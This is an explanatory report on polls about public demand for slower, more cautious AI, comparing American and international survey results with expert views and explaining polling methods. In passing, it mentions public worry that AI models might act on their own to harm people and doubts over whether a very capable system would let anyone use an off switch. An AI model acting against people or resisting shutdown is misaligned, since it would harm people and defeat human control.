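# Public demand for slower, more cautious AI, compared with what developers and experts want

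## What the disagreement is about and how it is measured

Most American adults think artificial intelligence (AI) is developing too fast, while AI researchers are divided. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center, 64% of US adults called the pace too fast and 8% too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that, among researchers who answered a question about pace in 2023, 38% preferred faster progress, 35% slower progress and 27% the current speed.

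The two surveys asked different questions, three years apart. AP-NORC asked Americans about the speed of AI development in their own country. Grace and colleagues asked researchers which rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. The contrast is still large enough to need explaining, and it matters in practice because a few companies decide when the most capable AI systems appear and governments decide what rules bind those companies.

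*What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies. It finds that people in the US and UK are more concerned than optimistic overall, and that many hold mixed or inconsistent views. It also finds that pollsters word their questions so differently that results are hard to compare.

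### Four opinions that polls run together

"Public caution" can mean any of four opinions. The first is concern, which is unease about AI or an expectation that it will do harm. The second is support for regulation, meaning binding rules. The third is a wish for slower development. The fourth is a wish for precaution, or proof of safety first, which means requiring evidence that a technology is safe before it goes ahead and accepting the delay.

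A person can support regulating AI without being concerned about it, wanting it developed more slowly, or requiring proof that it is safe before release. For example, a hypothetical pharmacist called Ruth expects AI to do more good than harm, so a pollster would count her as unconcerned. She still wants the government to regulate it, because she thinks anything sold to millions of people needs rules. But she would like the next medical models to arrive sooner, and she would not require anyone to prove them safe first, since patients are dying now of conditions that an imperfect model might catch.

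Ruth could hold other combinations of these views. If she feared AI but thought the government would only make things worse, she would be concerned but oppose regulation. If she thought AI was perfectly safe but wanted her son to finish retraining before it reached his trade, she would want slower development whatever the safety tests showed. Precaution is harder to separate from regulation, because a regulator is usually the one who demands the proof. But Ruth could want a strict test before release without wanting slower development, and hope that every company passes it next week.

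Actual respondents also separate their expectations of AI from their views on regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 US adults from June and July 2026. Similar shares of Democrats (41%) and Republicans (36%) expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years, but 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate it. Among people who used AI many times a month or almost every day, 29% expected a positive impact and 29% a negative one, yet 63% said the government had done too little.

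Wanting AI regulated is also different from wanting it stopped. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June 2026 poll that asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and preferred the same standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The institute is an advocacy group that wants such standards, so the result suits its position. Even allowing for that, the three-to-one margin over a ban suggests that many people who support regulation do not want AI stopped.

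Some survey questions make it impossible to separate support for slower AI development from support for getting it right. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) covers an Axios Harris poll in which 77% of US adults wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". A person who cares only about getting it right cannot say so without also endorsing slowness. Survey researchers call such a question double-barrelled, and the 77% does not measure either opinion alone.

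### Whose opinion

The public means the adults of a country, whether or not they use AI, as represented by a survey sample. Users are the people who have chosen to use a particular AI product. Companies learn what users want without a poll, through ratings, complaints and cancelled subscriptions, but people who don't use AI send no such signals.

In the Annenberg survey, 21% of adults had not used AI in the past month. Of these, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. A company that judged public opinion by its heaviest users would therefore see about half the pessimism found among non-users. The survey does not show why the groups differ. Using AI may make people less pessimistic about it, or pessimistic people may avoid it.

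Experts are people who research or build AI, but each survey defines the group differently. Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published in six leading technical venues, and 15% replied. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, surveyed a broader range of experts. Its *Why and how we compared the public's views of artificial intelligence* explains that they were authors and presenters at 21 conferences, on subjects that included business, ethics and health care as well as technical research, and that all of them lived in the United States. Nobody has a full list of AI experts to compare the sample with, so Pew treats the results as the views of only the 1,013 people who answered. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents know AI research but have no special skill at forecasting. Most of the experts in these surveys work in universities,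 where they have no say over when a company releases a model.

That power belongs to the developers, meaning the companies that build the most capable models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among them) and their leaders. This report counts employees separately when they disagree with the developers. Developers do not always want speed. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, noted that even leaders of these companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

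### How to read a poll

Pollsters recruit respondents in two main ways. For a probability panel, they choose people at random, usually by mailing letters to home addresses drawn from a near-complete national list, and nobody can volunteer. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up, often after seeing an advertisement that offered a reward. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three panels of each kind in 2021 against official data on 28 facts about topics such as voting and health. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8.

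Much of the extra error comes from people who click through surveys for the money. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) examined an opt-in survey of 11,114 Americans, 10% of whom claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Such respondents tend to say yes to everything. In this sample, 7% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, compared with 1% to 2% in probability panels in an earlier Pew study with a similar test. If the question is whether the government should regulate AI, these automatic yeses add to the apparent demand for regulation.

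Probability panels have problems too. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that 91% of the panel members sampled for one survey completed it, but the response rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, or counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits like age and education. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?* says that badly weighted probability polls have been far off in recent elections, and that opt-in polls sometimes match good probability polls on the overall opinion of all adults. An error of five or six points matters a great deal when a country splits 52 to 48, but little when it splits 80 to 9.

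The margin of error covers only error due to chance. In 19 surveys out of 20, chance alone would shift the result by no more than this margin. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin is at most 0.98/√*n*, or 2.7 points for Annenberg's 1,320 respondents. Annenberg says that weighting multiplies the variance by 1.67, which raises the margin to 2.7 × √1.67, or the 3.5 points it reports.

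Margins of error are much wider for small groups. The same arithmetic gives roughly 6 points for Annenberg's 483 heavy users and 8 for its 253 non-users. The 25-point gap between them in pessimism is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap in the share who say the government has done too little to regulate AI, 63% against 71%, could be.

The margin of sampling error doesn't cover errors that arise because questions are badly written or because some kinds of people are more likely to take part than others. It has no proper basis for opt-in samples, because the respondents weren't drawn at random. The pollster Langer (2026) reminded colleagues that AAPOR, their professional association, calls a margin of sampling error for such a sample "misleading".

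Question wording can distort poll results more than sampling does. Some people agree with whatever statement they are shown, which is called acquiescence bias. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that this bias is stronger among less educated and less informed respondents, and recommends asking respondents to choose between alternative statements.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used both formats in a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents said how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, then chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. China was among the countries with the highest agreement, but Chinese respondents' choices showed no statistically significant preference for safety over innovation. Some may have agreed out of habit, or they may want AI regulated without strongly wanting the rules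 to favour caution. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

A forced-choice question makes people pick between stated alternatives, and its main use is to show whether they hold an opinion even when it means giving something up. In 2025 Gallup found that 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, a figure that the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) repeats in a polling memo. Gallup also asked people to choose between such rules and faster development. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% would keep the rules even if AI developed more slowly, 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. The 80% figure is more informative than the 97% because the question stated the tradeoff. It shows that most people would accept delay, which is part of precaution, but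 not that they want AI to slow down. Gallup did not ask whether companies should have to prove safety first.

The results of a forced-choice question depend on the options it offers. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that 57% of voters favoured banning local data centres, the large computing sites that AI runs on, but support fell to 38% when standards were offered as an alternative. Roughly a third of the ban's supporters seem to have chosen it because they wanted something done and had no other option.

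Polls can also overstate an issue's salience, or how much people care about it compared with other issues. A poll about AI asks people about a subject they may not have thought about all week. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew asked which issue had mattered most to voters. When the economy was on a list of answers, 58% chose it, but only 35% named it when they answered in their own words. Respondents to an AI poll can sincerely call human control of AI "very important" and still vote based on grocery prices, and a politician who suspects this has little reason to act on the poll.

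People's answers to AI questions also change over time. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and the correlation between their two answers on AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Many people have not settled on a view, though they are not answering at random.

### The two questions

Some people argue that public input threatens safety, either because the public lacks the technical knowledge to judge the risks or because people would ask for whatever is convenient and pleasant to use. The claim is true if following the input would lead to a less safe system or policy than ignoring it. Majorities who want more caution look like evidence against the claim, but the strength of that evidence depends on which of the four opinions they hold and on whether the input comes from the public or from the users of a product.

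The other question is whether developers discount public caution selectively. They do so if they give public input less weight when it asks for caution than when equally good evidence shows a wish for something else, such as a friendlier chatbot or fewer refusals. A company can also have good reasons to set a poll aside, such as an opt-in sample, a leading question, or an issue that few people care much about. Showing selective discounting therefore requires comparing how the same developer treated both kinds of request and checking that the evidence behind them was of similar quality.

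## American polls on the pace of AI, and how far the answer depends on the question

The AP-NORC poll is the clearest recent measure of American opinion on the pace of AI. Between 24 and 28 September 2026, NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from its probability panel, online and by telephone. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% called AI development in the United States too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. The margin of sampling error was 2.9 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the majority.

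Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast", by 76% to 54%, according to Labow. The margin of error is wider for a subgroup, so the true Republican figure could be as low as about half.

AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Most also gave that rating to growing the economy and limiting environmental harm. Only about half gave it to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Republicans and Democrats agreed about human control, workers and innovation, but Republicans cared more about the economy and China, and Democrats more about the environment. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them very important without choosing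 between them. But they used the same scale for every goal, so the gap of some 30 points between human control and competition with China is hard to explain by careless answering.

Other pollsters have also asked whether AI is moving too fast, too slowly or at the right speed. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults from its own probability panel, and 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). YouGov (2026), polling for *The Economist* on 9–11 May, found 71% for too fast, 27% for about right and 2% for too slow. Three weeks later YouGov (2026) asked a similar question and found 65%, 22% and 1%.

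The answer options probably explain the six-point fall in three weeks, rather than cooling opinion. The early-May answers add up to 100%, so nobody was counted as unsure. The later ones add up to 88%, so about 12% must have given another answer or none. Among people who picked a speed, the share saying "too fast" was 71% in the first poll and 74% in the second. The same calculation gives 75% for Pew, where 16% were not sure, and 65% for AP-NORC.

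On that basis, AP-NORC's result is the lowest. AP-NORC asked about AI in the United States, whereas Pew and YouGov asked about AI in general, and some people may think the technology is moving too fast without wanting their own country to hold back. AP-NORC also asked several months later. Either difference could have affected the result. The type of panel seems to matter less, because YouGov's results are close to Pew's even though YouGov (2026) describes the source of its *Economist* samples as an opt-in panel. Careless respondents on opt-in panels therefore do not explain the majority.

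Differences between groups are much less stable. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 22 points in the AP-NORC poll but nine in YouGov's first May poll and five in its second. By late September leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown and President Trump had come out against one, so some Republicans may have followed the president. Different wording may also have contributed. The two pollsters found opposite patterns by age. In early May, 79% of Americans aged 65 and over told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30, while AP-NORC found more concern among the under-30s than among people over 60.

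### What each question tests

People can think AI is moving too fast without favouring any policy. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press for its report on the poll, fears that self-driving trucks will take his job, but he thinks AI is "going to evolve" and that he can do nothing to control it. Someone in his position might tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and have no view on what the government should do. Another person might give the same answer but want schools and labour laws to change faster while AI continues at its current pace.

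Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a slight majority of Americans found AI's progress faster than they had expected. This doesn't show that they think it is too fast, because an enthusiast could be delighted to give the same answer.

To learn what people would do about the pace of AI, pollsters have to offer them courses of action, as CBS News did in September 2026. Although most Americans were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, the headline result in *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) was that Americans overall want to slow AI development but not stop it. This fits the AI Policy Institute's finding that voters prefer safety standards to a ban.

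Other polls had people weigh caution against something else they value, or covered regulation but not pace. Fox News has done both, in polls run jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a December poll that compared support for a careful approach and a rapid one. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) covers a poll from the following May about the purpose of regulation. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) and Quinnipiac University (2026) report whether Americans think the government has done enough. The table gives these results beside those for the pace questions and Gallup's 2025 trade-off question.

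| Poll | Respondents | Choice | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults, probability panel | AI in the US is developing too fast, too slowly or about right | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right | Labow; Ortutay and Sanders |
| Pew, 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 adults, probability panel | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace; or not sure | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% about right, 16% not sure | Gottfried and colleagues |
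| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | US adults, opt-in panel | The pace of AI development is too fast, too slow or about right | 71% too fast, 2% too slow, 27% about right | YouGov |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | US adults, opt-in panel | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 65% too quickly, 1% too slowly, 22% about right | YouGov |
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters, drawn at random from a voter file | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the US, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid | Balara |
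| Fox News, 15–18 May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from a voter file | Regulation should put protecting the public first, or promoting innovation | 80% public, 19% innovation | Balara |
| Gallup with SCSP, 2025 | US adults, nationally representative | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% rules, 9% speed, 11% unsure | Vigers and Lall |
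| Annenberg, 17 February–20 March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens, probability panel | The government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI | 65% too little, 8% too much, 26% about right | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 March 2026 | US adults | The government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not | 74% not enough, 13% enough, 13% no answer | Quinnipiac University |

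Three of the results in the table are close to 80%, and all three come from questions in which the cautious answer sounds sensible. Few people will say they favor carelessness or oppose protecting the public. Fox's May question also assumed there would be regulation and asked only what it should be for. It measures people's priorities well enough, but a voter who wanted only a single modest rule could still have picked "protecting the public".

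Gallup did mention delay as a drawback, but it asked whether the government should "maintain" rules or reduce them, and people tend to dislike losing a protection more than they want a new one. Gallup did not specify which rules, and Congress had passed no general law on AI safety that it could have meant. The 80% may therefore overstate how many people would accept delay in exchange for rules that do not yet exist.

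Fewer people choose the cautious option when it sounds more burdensome. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of respondents preferred strict regulation of AI and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Strict regulation still led by more than two to one, but its share was 21 points below the share who put the public ahead of innovation in the Fox poll. The word "strict" probably explains a good part of that gap, though differences between the samples may explain some of it.

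Annenberg and Quinnipiac asked nearly the same question in the same season, but their results differed by nine points. The reason seems to be that only Annenberg offered a middle option. It let people say that the government had done "about the right amount", and 26% did, while 1% were unsure. Quinnipiac asked only whether the government was doing enough. On Annenberg's figures, 34% of adults think it has done the right amount or too much and so should have answered yes, but only 13% did, and another 13% gave no answer. A middle option apparently attracts people with no firm opinion, who without it either decline to answer or say the government is doing too little. Both polls found that a majority want more regulation, but the true share could be nearer two-thirds than three-quarters.

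The information people receive before a question can affect their answers as much as the question itself. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a University of Maryland group that briefs respondents before asking for their views, cites forecasts of AI's economic benefits in its questionnaire. It then lists failures of existing systems, such as incorrect information and unintended bias against some groups, before turning to possible rules. Such a briefing gives people something to reason with, but it also means that their answers no longer represent the views of a public that has not read it.

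Most Americans favor caution on AI, but they disagree about who should exercise it. In Fox's December poll, 28% of voters said the technology industry itself should oversee AI, 26% chose state governments and 24% chose Congress, while about 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. In the Gallup survey, 54% thought the government should write rules for AI companies and 53% thought companies should write a shared set together, so some people must have chosen both. Only 16% would let each company make its own. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Many people evidently want more regulation from a government they do not expect to regulate well. About 6 in 10 also lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly.

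### When the question mentions China

About 8 in 10 voters chose the careful approach in Fox's December question, even though one of the answers included the usual argument against slowing down in the United States, that China would not slow down and would take the lead. Balara reports that majorities in every group chose the careful approach, though men, Republicans, conservatives and voters over 65 were more willing than others to forge ahead.

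So a majority still favors caution when the question mentions China. This doesn't show whether Americans would let China overtake them. A voter could choose careful development while believing that the United States would stay ahead anyway, and nothing in the question ruled that out. Both answers also mentioned a benefit (managing risks in one case, beating China in the other) but no drawback.

In the Gallup survey, many people wanted both caution and American leadership in AI. Vigers and Lall report that 79% of adults thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% would keep safety rules even if that meant developing AI more slowly. At least 59% must therefore have held both views (80 + 79 − 100). Confidence in winning does not fully explain the support for rules, since only 12% thought the country was moving ahead, while 22% thought it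 was falling behind. Those who favored keeping the rules included 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. The result is more persuasive because Gallup's partner and sponsor for the survey was the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology.

These people might see no conflict, because they expect rules to slow AI only a little or think that unsafe AI would be no advantage. They might also not have thought about it, and answers to a question Annenberg asked in the spring of 2026 suggest that many haven't. Asked what effect AI would have on "U.S. competition with China", 5% expected a positive effect, 43% expected a negative one and 30% were not sure. It's unclear what respondents meant by a negative effect. Some might have meant that America would lose ground and others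 that the rivalry would turn dangerous, and Annenberg's press release describes the question as being about relations between the two countries.

Countries could get around the problem by slowing down together, but support for working with other countries depends heavily on which ones people have in mind. In Fox's May poll, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. About 6 in 10 Democrats favoured coordination, and about 6 in 10 Republicans favoured acting independently. When Gallup asked about developing AI with "allies and friendly countries", 42% favoured a broad coalition, 19% a smaller group of close allies and 14% going it alone. An agreement to slow down would be of little use without China, which is not an ally. None of these questions tested whether people would still want a slower pace if China refused to join,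 which is the point politicians disagree on.

### Polls by campaign groups

Polls about the most powerful future systems come mainly from organisations with a position on them. The Future of Life Institute organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for it. That autumn it also surveyed 2,000 American adults about expert-level and superhuman AI (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

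Respondents could say that expert-level AI and superhuman AI should each be developed as quickly as possible, through normal business processes, only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe, or never. For expert-level AI, a majority said never or only after such confirmation, and just under 1 in 10 chose one of the other two answers. For superhuman AI, just under two-thirds said never or only after confirmation.

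The institute combines two quite different answers, "never" and "only after confirming", as the views of people who are "not bought in". The total includes both people who would forbid superhuman AI for good and people who would welcome it the day after a convincing safety test. Both groups would oppose building it now, which is the institute's main point, but the total doesn't show support for a permanent ban. It measures precaution better than the polls in the table do, because "only after confirming" makes proof of safety a condition of going ahead.

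Other results from the same survey are weaker evidence. Nearly three-quarters wanted development to be slow and heavily regulated, which again combines two opinions in one answer. Half thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards", a condition that makes the statement easy to accept. When YouGov asked about catastrophe without such a condition, 22% agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, and 50% disagreed, though this is a far more extreme claim. Most Americans seem to expect serious harm from carelessness, but not extinction.

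In a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), voters preferred mandatory safety standards, which AIPI itself wants, and 86% supported an off switch. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that the respondents came from web panels and that the pollsters weighted them partly by whether they had passed attention checks, which should reduce the number of careless yes answers. But it is hard to think of a reason to oppose an off switch. It requires no sacrifice from respondents, and the engineering question of whether a very capable system would let anyone use it does not come up in a poll.

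Each group found a majority for the policy it prefers. The two findings are compatible, since a rule that systems must pass a safety test before release is both a standard and a temporary ban on systems that fail. But each group chose the options it offered respondents, and a reader who saw only one poll would get a different idea of how far the public wants to go than a reader who saw only the other.

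Independent polls confirm the direction of these results and some of the specifics. AP-NORC found that 8 in 10 supported human control, which is close to the figure for the off switch. Gallup found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% the companies themselves. This shows support for testing first, but not that 72% would keep a useful product off the market until it passed. In the polls discussed here, only the Future of Life Institute asked people directly about anything like that condition.

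The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank generally friendly to new technology, found milder views. Its *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that 42% of voters expected AI to be more helpful and 39% more harmful, and that economic disruption worried them more than loss of human control. About 4 in 10 said that AI made them feel worried, a lower share than three years earlier. In Fox's December poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years before. The think tank's poll and Fox's independent one therefore show worry moving in opposite directions. The think tank asked whether AI made people feel worried, while Fox asked how worried they were, which suggests worry as the natural response. The think tank's figures are a reason not to treat any one measure of concern as the mood of the country, but they reveal little about views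 on pace or regulation, where the independent polls all show a majority on one side.

### How much of it is yes-saying

Most of the evidence for public caution comes from questions that leave little room for acquiescence bias, the tendency to say yes regardless of the question. Respondents chose between "too fast", "too slow" and "about right", or between the paired alternatives in Fox's and Gallup's polls. The bias is more likely to have affected Gallup's finding of 97% support for having some rules, and the support for an off switch.

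YouGov's second May poll shows this bias, or at least how easily people agree. YouGov showed respondents five statements about AI from public figures, with the names removed. Majorities agreed with both optimistic statements from company leaders: 65% with Google's Sundar Pichai that AI will open up new ways of doing things that people cannot yet imagine, and 54% with OpenAI's Sam Altman that it will change jobs much as earlier technologies did. An AI company could have commissioned the same two questions and announced that the public shared its outlook. But only 22% agreed with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's statement about extinction, so people do not agree with everything they are shown, or with every alarming claim about AI.

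In a September 2024 YouGov poll about regulating 40 industries, cited by Public Citizen, 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, the highest share for any industry. AI also came first among Trump's supporters, 66% of whom wanted more. A habit of saying yes, or a general liking for regulation, should raise the figures for all 40 industries about equally, so it can't explain why AI came first. Public Citizen campaigns for regulation and chose which polls to list, but YouGov conducted the poll.

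### How strongly people hold these views

In Fox's May poll, 40% of voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent. The question did not require them to compare AI regulation with other issues.

How people see the parties helps explain why such views might have little effect on elections. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% had more trust in the Democrats and 21% in the Republicans. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the 2024 Democratic candidate, would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. People answered "about the same" most often on AI regulation, at 24%. People who want slower AI have no obvious party to vote for, so if few of them vote on the issue, that doesn't show they care little about it.

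Opinion has shifted most on data centres. In February and March 2026, 49% of Annenberg's respondents opposed new ones in their area, and by June and July 61% did. The share strongly opposed rose from 31% to 44%. Most of the same people took part in both waves, so a change in the sample can't be the cause. Over the same months, the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, which could be chance. People may oppose a large building that could raise local electricity bills without wanting AI to slow down. But AI needs data centres, so blocking one slows development a little.

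Worry about jobs is much less uniform. In early May YouGov asked people how worried they were that AI would replace jobs that they or their families depended on, and 25% were very worried, 26% somewhat, 25% slightly and 24% not at all. Three-quarters of the very worried were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, compared with about a third of those not worried at all. Perhaps a quarter of the country sees AI as a threat to their household's income, and the rest of the "too fast" majority may hold their opinion less strongly.

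Rising use of AI is weak evidence that people are content with its pace. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in early 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, and sceptics can argue that people who thought AI was going too fast might be expected to avoid it. But one person's decision to give up chatbots would have no noticeable effect on how fast companies develop AI, and it might put that person at a disadvantage at work. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers report, says that people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who spoke to the Associated Press, regularly uses AI to write assignments and is frustrated that the government won't regulate it.

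### Whether caution has grown since 2023

The longest consistent series of polls suggests that concern about AI rose early and then leveled off. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, with the latest reading in June 2026. The rise came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many people encountered a capable AI system for the first time.

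Other series kept rising. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cites YouGov polling in which negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. In 2024, 72% wanted more regulation of AI, up 15 points from a similar poll a year earlier. The share answering "not enough" in Quinnipiac's polling rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. By contrast, Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes in the Bentley-Gallup survey improved for two years, then cooled in 2026, most sharply among young adults.

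Pew's flat trend may hide some of this movement. Pew asks whether people feel more concerned or more excited, so someone who was already more concerned in 2023 and is now alarmed gives the same answer. More specific fears have grown in Pew's data. The share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. But the share who were equally concerned and excited barely changed, from 36% in 2023 to 37% in 2026, and it should have shrunk if many people were still moving from mixed feelings to concern.

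These series all measure concern or demand for regulation, so they cannot show whether support for slower development has grown. A majority answered "too fast" to every question about pace in 2026, but the questions span only eight months and are worded differently, and a change in the answer options alone could produce differences as large as those between the results.

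## Polls across countries: where caution is the majority view and where it is not

Few countries are as wary of AI as the United States, so American opinion does not represent opinion elsewhere well. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey conducted in 25 countries in the first half of 2025. Pew asked 28,333 people abroad and 5,023 Americans a question about concern and excitement over AI that it has long used in its American surveys.

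Half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, as were 49% of people in Australia, 48% in Brazil, 47% in Greece and 45% in Canada. The share was 39% in Britain, 29% in Germany, 19% in India and 16% in South Korea. Across the 25 countries, the median shares were 34% more concerned, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% more excited.

None of the 25 countries had a clear majority who were mainly concerned, but the concerned outnumbered the excited in all except Israel and South Korea. Many people felt equally concerned and excited, which makes it easy to exaggerate in either direction. In South Korea this group was 61%, so a campaigner could truthfully say that 77% of South Koreans were at least as concerned as excited, and a company could say that 83% were at least as excited as concerned.

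Other surveys find a broadly similar regional pattern with different questions. *The British reserve* (2026), by the polling company Ipsos, covers the latest AI Monitor, its annual survey, which reached 32 countries in 2026. On average, 50% of people said products and services using AI made them nervous, and 51% said they made them excited. In Britain, 62% were nervous and 29% excited, and Ipsos groups Britain with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand as anxious English-speaking countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of AI statistics from Stanford University, reports that people in China and Indonesia were the most excited in the 2025 AI Monitor, and that fewer than half of the people there were nervous. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points in a year, more than in any other country.

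Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a June 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, followed by the French, British and Germans. Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

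Brazil is therefore near the worried end in Pew's survey and near the hopeful end in Public First's. Both results could be right. A clerk in São Paulo might expect AI to improve the country's hospitals and still dislike it spreading through her own office. A country's place in these rankings depends partly on the question asked, so no single ranking can show how caution varies around the world.

### Support for regulation, and trust in those who would regulate

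Demand for regulation extends well beyond the countries that worry most about AI. English, Posthofen and colleagues (2026) report YouGov surveys of almost 25,000 people in 12 Western countries, mostly conducted in September and December 2025. Respondents chose whether it was more important for governments to put effective regulations in place, "even if this slows down the development of AI", or to let AI develop freely with less regulation. A majority chose regulation in every country, from 55% in Romania and 59% in Germany to 76% in Australia and 78% in Britain. Support for free development was below 25% in every country and only 8% in Britain. Like Gallup's American question, this one measures whether people would accept slower development, not whether they want it.

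Spain had the most favourable view of AI in the study, with 37% positive and 20% negative, yet 73% of Spaniards chose regulation. Germans viewed AI less favourably, with feelings evenly split, but were less keen on regulating it. This suggests that demand for rules reflects more than fear of AI.

Ipsos (2026) got very different results in a survey that Google paid for. It interviewed roughly 21,000 adults in 21 countries in September and October 2025. According to Stanford HAI, 58% prioritized advancing science, medicine and other fields, while 41% prioritized protecting industries through regulation. At least 46% chose science in each of the 19 countries that Stanford HAI charts.

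Wording can explain the difference between the two surveys. Changing opinion is an unlikely explanation, because both surveys covered Britain, the United States, Germany and Spain and took place within a few months of each other. Google asked people to choose between medical progress and protection for industries, which sounds like shielding established businesses from competition, while YouGov asked them to choose between effective rules and freedom for an industry. Neither question was neutral, but YouGov at least told people that caution might mean delay.

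AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) adds three countries outside the West. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, surveyed 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States in April 2025. In all six countries, people on the whole opposed letting technology companies develop AI without government restrictions, and wanted the government to decide when AI is safe. A tendency to agree with survey statements is unlikely to explain the first result, because respondents had to disagree with a statement to express support for rules.

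The same people wanted only high-risk AI systems regulated, and many were ambivalent about the regulatory statements in general. Asked to choose three things that regulation should protect, they put human rights first in every country, but technological innovation was also a popular choice in Japan, South Africa and the United States. Their answers are more consistent with support for targeted rules than for slowing AI in general.

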